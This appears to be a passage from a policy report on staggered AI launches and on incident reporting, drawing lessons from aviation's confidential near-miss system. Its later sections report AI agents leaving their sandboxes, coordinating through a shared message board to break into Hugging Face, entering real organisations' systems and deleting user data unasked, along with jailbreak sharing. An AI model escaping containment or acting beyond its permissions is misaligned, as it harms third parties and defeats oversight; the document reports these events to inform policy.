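Google used the month to change how Bard handled personal data. The Irish Times (2023) reports that Google added clear notices about how it used and stored data, let people refuse to have their conversations reviewed, and planned to look at the service again after three months. The commission credited Google with "increased transparency and changes to controls for users", according to Akin Gump's *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard* (2023).

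The delay to Bard's European launch improved the product, but the improvements don't seem to have come from anything that happened in the countries that had Bard first. According to CPO Magazine's *Google Bard Is Greenlit in Europe After Addressing EU Privacy Concerns*, the commission relented after a meeting with Google's executives and staff. The commission could have asked for the same notices even if nobody had used the chatbot yet.

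Britain was in a position to supply better evidence. On 15 June its data protection regulator, the ICO (2023), wrote to Google asking how many data protection requests and complaints British users had made about Bard since January, and what they were about. It also asked whether Google had assessed how likely children were to use Bard. A region where Bard launched later would want answers to these questions. But the ICO asked for them by 6 July, so even if Google replied on time and the ICO passed the reply straight to Irish officials, they would have had a week to use it.

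The commission later opened an inquiry into PaLM 2, the language model behind Bard (ABC News, *Google's AI model faces European Union scrutiny from privacy watchdog*). The notices and controls had evidently not settled its doubts about the model itself.

Other products reached the EU months after the United States, including Meta's social network Threads and Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's devices. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that limits how the largest technology companies use their power, and Meta cited regulatory uncertainty. Such a company is waiting for its lawyers to work out what a law requires, which it can't learn from users in other countries. It may also hope that disappointed customers will put pressure on the regulator, so we should treat its account of the delay with some caution.

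### Italy without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT when people there were already using it, and they lost access from 1 April 2023. The Garante said that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, and accused the company of failing to check users' ages.

The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), a notice of 12 April, gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet several conditions. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data before people signed up. It had to let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, correct or delete false statements about themselves and object to its use of their data. Returning users had to state their age. Since a child can type a false age, the Garante also wanted an age verification system by 30 September.

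ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. In response to the ban, OpenAI gave all European users a form to keep their chats out of its training data, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. ANSA (2023) reports that some of the new information was also available to people outside Europe.

Three years after the ban, Europeans had new forms to fill in but still no ruling on whether OpenAI had trained its models lawfully. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but a court in Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. PPC Land reports that the court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken data protection law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the fine as the only one of its kind in Europe.

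### What Italian programmers lost

The ban also gave economists an unusual experiment, because everyone in Italy lost ChatGPT on the same day while people in neighbouring countries kept it. When people choose whether to adopt a tool, its effects are hard to measure because those who adopt it may differ from those who don't.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied Italy's ban on ChatGPT in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. They followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared the four working days before the ban with the first four after it, stopping before Easter. To isolate the ban's effect, they subtracted the change in the other countries from the change in Italy. For example, if the share of active programmers fell by three percentage points in Italy and two elsewhere, they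 would attribute one point to the ban.

Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italy's ban on ChatGPT had no clear effect on GitHub users' overall output. About 23% of users produced something on an average day, and the ban did not measurably change that share. Italians did resolve fewer issues, which are bug reports and requests attached to a project. Among less experienced users, who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, output rose by about two percentage points, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's wrong answers had been costing these users time, though they acknowledge that it may just have distracted them. After they corrected for testing many outcomes, the result for accepted changes held up well, but the rise in output became doubtful.

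*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), the first version of the 2024 paper, gave a very different impression, reporting that the output of Italian programmers fell by around 50% for two working days. That figure came from a smaller sample of about 8,000 users and measured only software releases, which are rare. The daily chance that a programmer published a release fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%, and only among people who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Broader measures of their work showed no significant change. The 2024 paper replaces this version, so the 50% figure is not a good estimate of the ban's effect.

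Four days is also a short time in a software project. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) tracked 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. They found that losing ChatGPT cut productivity by 6.4%, measured by new projects, saved changes and proposed additions to shared code. It also cut people's take-up of new programming languages by 8.4%. After ChatGPT returned, programmers reviewed and discussed one another's work 9.6% more. Beginners lost the most productivity, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

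The longer study is a better guide to what a region loses when a launch is delayed, because delays usually last months and a 6% loss is hard to detect in four days. The figure for programming languages matters most here because people who get a tool late also start learning with it late, so they may still be beginners after users elsewhere have gained experience. Both studies cover only programmers who work in public on GitHub, though, and ChatGPT was much worse at programming in 2023 than today's models are, so losing access now would probably do more harm.

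### How leaky the ban was

Italians could get around the ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky used the other EU countries to estimate the expected level of Google searches about VPNs in Italy. On the first working day after the ban, searches were 52 points above that estimate on an index from 0 to 100, and over the working week they averaged about 21 points above it. They also found that about 9% more Italians connected to Tor, a network that hides where its users are, through its unlisted entry points, which are harder to detect. The number who used its ordinary entry points barely changed.

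Neither figure shows how many people reached ChatGPT. The searches fell back within days, perhaps because people had found a way in or had given up. The ban probably worked better in offices than at home, because many employers forbid VPNs on work computers.

When people can still use a delayed product, the delay protects them less and is less useful for measuring the product's effects. If some Italians kept using ChatGPT, a comparison with France understates the tool's effect, so Kreitmeir and Raschky call their results a lower bound. Programmers could also still use other tools, such as GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type. Kreitmeir and Raschky list Bard as an alternative, but Google did not open it in Italy until July.

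### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government tried to limit access by nationality instead of location. On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from providing them to any foreign national. Fortune (2026) reports that this included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. A website can usually detect which country a visitor is in, but not their nationality. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

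Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the next two and a half weeks. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. The security leaders who wrote the open letter in June had made much the same point.

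Anthropic still built the new filter. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards with and without it and, according to Anthropic, judged them extraordinarily strong both times. If so, the filter can't have added much safety in return for the extra harmless requests it blocked.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. At that point Anthropic was still negotiating access for other members of Project Glasswing, including the foreign ones.

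Comparing Fable with weaker models probably took a few days at most, and the government could have asked for the comparison before it issued the order. The lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is was the harder problem. Anthropic began drafting criteria with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The criteria are how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion.

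If governments adopt that scale, it would be a lesson for institutions. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce. But nobody could learn how the public uses Fable during these weeks, because the public didn't have it.

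### GPT-5.6, one customer at a time

While the order against Anthropic was still in force, the government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. An executive order of 2 June had directed federal agencies to design a scheme in which companies could voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' early access to powerful models. The scheme did not exist yet, so the two sides improvised. According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), OpenAI sent the government the names of customers, the government gave its views, and only customers it had cleared could use the model.

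OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards stopped misuse and still let honest users get their work done. When a request looks risky, the system may pause GPT-5.6 mid-answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, so the safeguard can annoy users with delays as well as refusals. Meanwhile, hired experts spent two more weeks trying to break the safeguards.

Approved customers are well placed to report needless refusals. If the safeguards wrongly blocked one request in 200, a firm that sent 1,000 a day would have five wrongly refused every day and would soon complain. But like the vetted users of Mythos, these customers could hardly show whether attackers would get past the safeguards, which only the hired experts were testing. Soon after the public release, users reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently deleted people's data without being asked, a fault that neither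 the customers nor the experts had been looking for.

OpenAI opened the models to everyone on 9 July, so the preview lasted less than half of the 30 days envisioned in the executive order.

The way the government picked customers also drew criticism. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the approach a "backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, complained that it had no consistent rules. The government published no criteria, and customers it turned down had no way to appeal. This falls short of the public approval van de Poel has in mind, because outsiders did not know what officials were checking.

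### When waiting teaches something

If a chatbot harmed some teenagers after six months of regular use, a four-month delay like Bard's would end before anyone could see the harm. A region that waited a year could see it in time, but only if schools, doctors or regulators in the early countries had recorded it and shared the records. The company would also have to be willing to change the product. Even then, the late region might get a newer model than the one that did the harm.

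None of these delays was long enough or well enough organised for that. Google and OpenAI learned what European privacy regulators wanted, and American officials learned that they had no scale for judging jailbreaks, but they could all have learned this by talking before the launch. The ICO's letter was a rare attempt to collect complaints from a country that already had the product while another was still waiting for it.

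The best evidence from any of the delays came from economists who noticed the Italian ban and studied it using GitHub's public records. A regulator planning to delay a product could design such a study in advance by choosing a comparison country and deciding what to measure. The study could also cover more than programming. For example, Italian schools went without ChatGPT for most of April 2023 while French schools kept it, and teachers in both countries could have reported what changed.

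## Who receives the lessons of a rollout

Unlike GitHub's records, the results of a staged rollout are usually private. A company sees its own canary measurements, A/B tests and preview feedback, and others learn only what it publishes.

### Why results stay inside the company

Much of what a company learns from a rollout would be useless to anyone else. If a canary shows that a new version uses too much memory on one firm's servers, no other firm has that version to fix. But some findings apply to other developers, such as OpenAI's discovery that training on users' ratings can make a chatbot flatter them, and companies have reasons to keep even those private.

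Companies have reasons not to share what they learn from a rollout. A/B tests show which features people like, which would help a competitor. Preview feedback may include customers' private conversations. A written account of a known fault can become evidence in a lawsuit if the fault later hurts somebody, and a company that publishes its failures while its rivals don't may look careless by comparison. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers, warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that information sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors.

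CrowdStrike and Cloudflare published detailed reports on outages that their customers had already noticed. A company has much less reason to disclose a fault that its canary release caught.

### How a pilot's report travels

Aviation had the same problem until the 1970s. On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514, approaching Dulles Airport near Washington in poor visibility, misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Investigators found that six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

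The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then asked NASA to run a confidential reporting system, because NASA neither punishes pilots nor investigates accidents. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976 and now typically receives more than 10,000 reports a month, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). It collects reports of near misses and hazards. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and publishes its findings.

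Suppose a pilot taxiing in heavy rain nearly turns onto closed pavement because the painted cross on it is hard to see. She fills in a NASA form online. Two analysts, themselves experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read it within five working days, and one may phone her with questions. If the report describes a hazard, they send an alert without her name to whoever can fix it. NASA returns the identifying part of the form to her as proof of filing and destroys the original. It may add an anonymous version to a public database. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes a real alert from 2023 about markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the area met the standards but that it would repaint and enlarge the cross and move it closer to the runway.

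NASA has sent more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports it has received, but it can't order anyone to act on them. Together, the reports have also provided evidence for larger changes, such as the 1981 Sterile Cockpit Rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during the critical parts of a flight.

Pilots have a selfish reason to file reports. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if the violation was accidental, she reported it within ten days, and she had no other violation in the previous five years. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

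NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA does not verify the reports submitted to the system. An increase in reports may mean that people are more willing to file them, so the total is a poor measure of how dangerous flying is. NASA also accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

### The channels for AI

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that AI has no widely adopted system for reporting near misses. AI has several partial reporting channels, with different rules.

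| Channel | Who reports | What | How soon | Who can read it | Reports known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | The developer | Test results and known faults, as it chooses | Usually at launch | Anyone | All public |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six member companies | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities | Voluntary | Members | No figure published |
| Public incident databases | Anyone, often from news stories | Harm and, in some databases, near harm | No deadline | Anyone | All entries public |
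| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of AI systems | Serious incidents | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | National authorities | Not known |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State officials | None public |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most powerful models | The same incidents as in California | 72 hours | State officials | None, as the law starts in January 2027 |
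| Government institutes | Official testers | What they find in models they receive | By agreement | The developer and government, sometimes the public | Some public |
| Outside evaluators | Experts whom the developer lets in | What the agreement allows | By agreement | The developer, sometimes the public | Some public |

System cards are the easiest to read, but the developer decides what goes in them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the adoption of system cards as uneven.

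The agreement that the Forum's members signed in March 2025 is the nearest thing to United telling TWA. It lets Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange jailbreaks, information about people trying to steal or manipulate models, and findings about dangerous abilities. They may use what they receive only for safety and security. The Forum says in its *Progress Update* that members have shared collections of jailbreaks and that this has supported their efforts to make their models safer. It doesn't say how many faults one company fixed because another had warned it, or give an example. The full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't check what members have promised.

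Public databases make lessons available to everyone. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and includes near harm, while the OECD's incident monitor collects news reports of actual harm. But neither can list a fault that stayed inside a company's canary group.

The EU requires providers to report serious incidents but not near misses. A provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious incidents, such as violations of fundamental rights.

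*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) recommended a system in which both developers and users report problems after release, and cited aviation's ASRS as an example of confidential reporting. The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed that September lets members of the public report a "critical safety incident", but such an incident must normally involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is when a model, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

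The law exempts the reports from public records requests, according to its text on Counsel Stack. From 1 January 2027 the state must publish an anonymous annual summary, which will be outsiders' first chance to learn how many reports there have been. Mission Local reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

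Government testers depend on what companies send them. The UK's AI Security Institute published its own evaluation of Mythos Preview but reportedly did not evaluate Mythos 5.1.

Outside evaluators can see more, including internal records, when they work inside a laboratory. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI had already let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate the attack on Hugging Face. From their August report, other developers learned that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had found a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the investigation to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregularities in May. The investigators also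 agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked.

Evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to accept such terms. METR employee Rif Saurous told the California senate that auditors are under "soft pressure" to keep good relations with the laboratories, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). In November a panel appointed by Newsom suggested that the state license auditors and consider assigning their work.

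### July's warning and May's silence

The best-documented case of one AI company learning from another came from the same attack. Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that somebody had broken into its systems. On 21 July (Faegre Drinker, 2026), OpenAI disclosed that its own models had done it. Anthropic then searched 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which someone had mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet and Anthropic's models, believing they were still in an exercise, had got into the systems of real organisations. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told California legislators on 10 August that the company ran the search "because of this incident" (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026).

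Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, which is faster than anything in the Danish wind industry. Meta also disclosed a similar breakout. But the tests that went wrong at Anthropic dated back to April, so the evidence had been in its logs for up to three months before a rival's accident gave it a reason to look. Anthropic already had another reason. In April a researcher had challenged an early version of Mythos to break out of an isolated system, and the model went on to reach the wider internet, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Nobody took this as a sign that other models were getting out by accident, perhaps because the challenge was deliberate.

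OpenAI apparently didn't pass on the lesson of a May 2026 incident in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. The public didn't learn of OpenAI's connection to it until Reuters reported it in September. The Forum's agreement covers findings about models acting on their own, so OpenAI could have told the other five members privately. We can't rule out that it did, but Anthropic traces its search to the July disclosure, which suggests that no earlier warning had prompted one. A warning in May might have led Anthropic to look two months sooner.

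This closely resembles what happened in 1974, when a lucky escape taught one company something that others needed to know. But United recognised at once that its crew had nearly hit a mountain, while it isn't clear how much OpenAI understood in May.

California's reporting law made no difference in either case. A state official, Jonathan Snow, said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", because nobody died or was injured. Each lesson reached other companies only when somebody published it, and OpenAI published its part after the victim had gone public.

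Since then even OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Newsom's panel wants companies to report more kinds of incidents, and within 48 hours. A draft federal bill would require reports to federal regulators but suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

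### Shared details can help attackers

A report that explains how a model escaped its sandbox or how someone bypassed its safeguards may also serve as instructions. Security researchers have long dealt with this problem by keeping a software flaw private, usually for 90 days, while its maker repairs it.

This works less well for AI, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on another's, in which case telling one maker isn't enough. The Forum's private exchange suits this problem better than publication does, but it reaches only six companies. The Forum plans to invite other developers but hasn't said when.

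Many lessons can be shared without the dangerous details. OpenAI's models escaped through an internal service that fetched software packages from the internet, and another company can inspect its own package service without knowing which flaw the models used. Aviation analysts remove names from reports but keep the hazard, so a pilot can learn that an approach is easy to misread without knowing whose crew misread it. An AI analyst would also have to remove the details that would let someone repeat the attack, which takes more judgement. With so few companies in the field, rivals could probably still guess whose report it was.

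### Companies may stop looking

A company that must report every fault it finds may prefer not to find them. The Forum warns that companies will share less if joining a discussion can trigger a legal duty to report, and it would keep the reporting of near misses voluntary. Its members would have to obey any wider duty, so they have an interest in a narrow one. The worry is still reasonable, since *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites the Biological Weapons Convention as a case where fear of exposing trade secrets led to under-reporting.

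Aviation protects people who report problems so that they have less reason to hide them. A 2014 EU regulation combines compulsory and voluntary reporting with a rule that authorities remove names and don't punish honest mistakes. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises the researcher Chatzipanagiotis's proposal to improve the EU's AI rules in the same way, by separating reports from liability and creating an independent body to investigate.

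The analogy is weaker than it looks, because the American waiver protects a pilot from losing her licence, whereas an AI company fears lawsuits and lost customers. The waiver also doesn't cover accidents, and the Hugging Face break-in was closer to an accident than a near miss, so a similar one wouldn't have helped OpenAI. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over attacks by its agents. Other companies may conclude that disclosure is expensive, though OpenAI could hardly have kept the break-in secret once Hugging Face had announced it.

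A protected channel for individuals would be closer to what ASRS does. An engineer who sees a test environment connected to the internet by mistake could report it without the company's permission, so the company couldn't keep the fault quiet by not looking for it. People notice things that monitoring misses. In a study that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. California already protects some employees who report serious risks, and the panel wants to extend that protection to contractors and former staff.

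The Forum also objects that short deadlines produce unreliable reports, because a company can't find the cause of a failure in two days. California's form requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, not the cause. The company can amend the report later. Pilots can likewise report what happened without knowing why.
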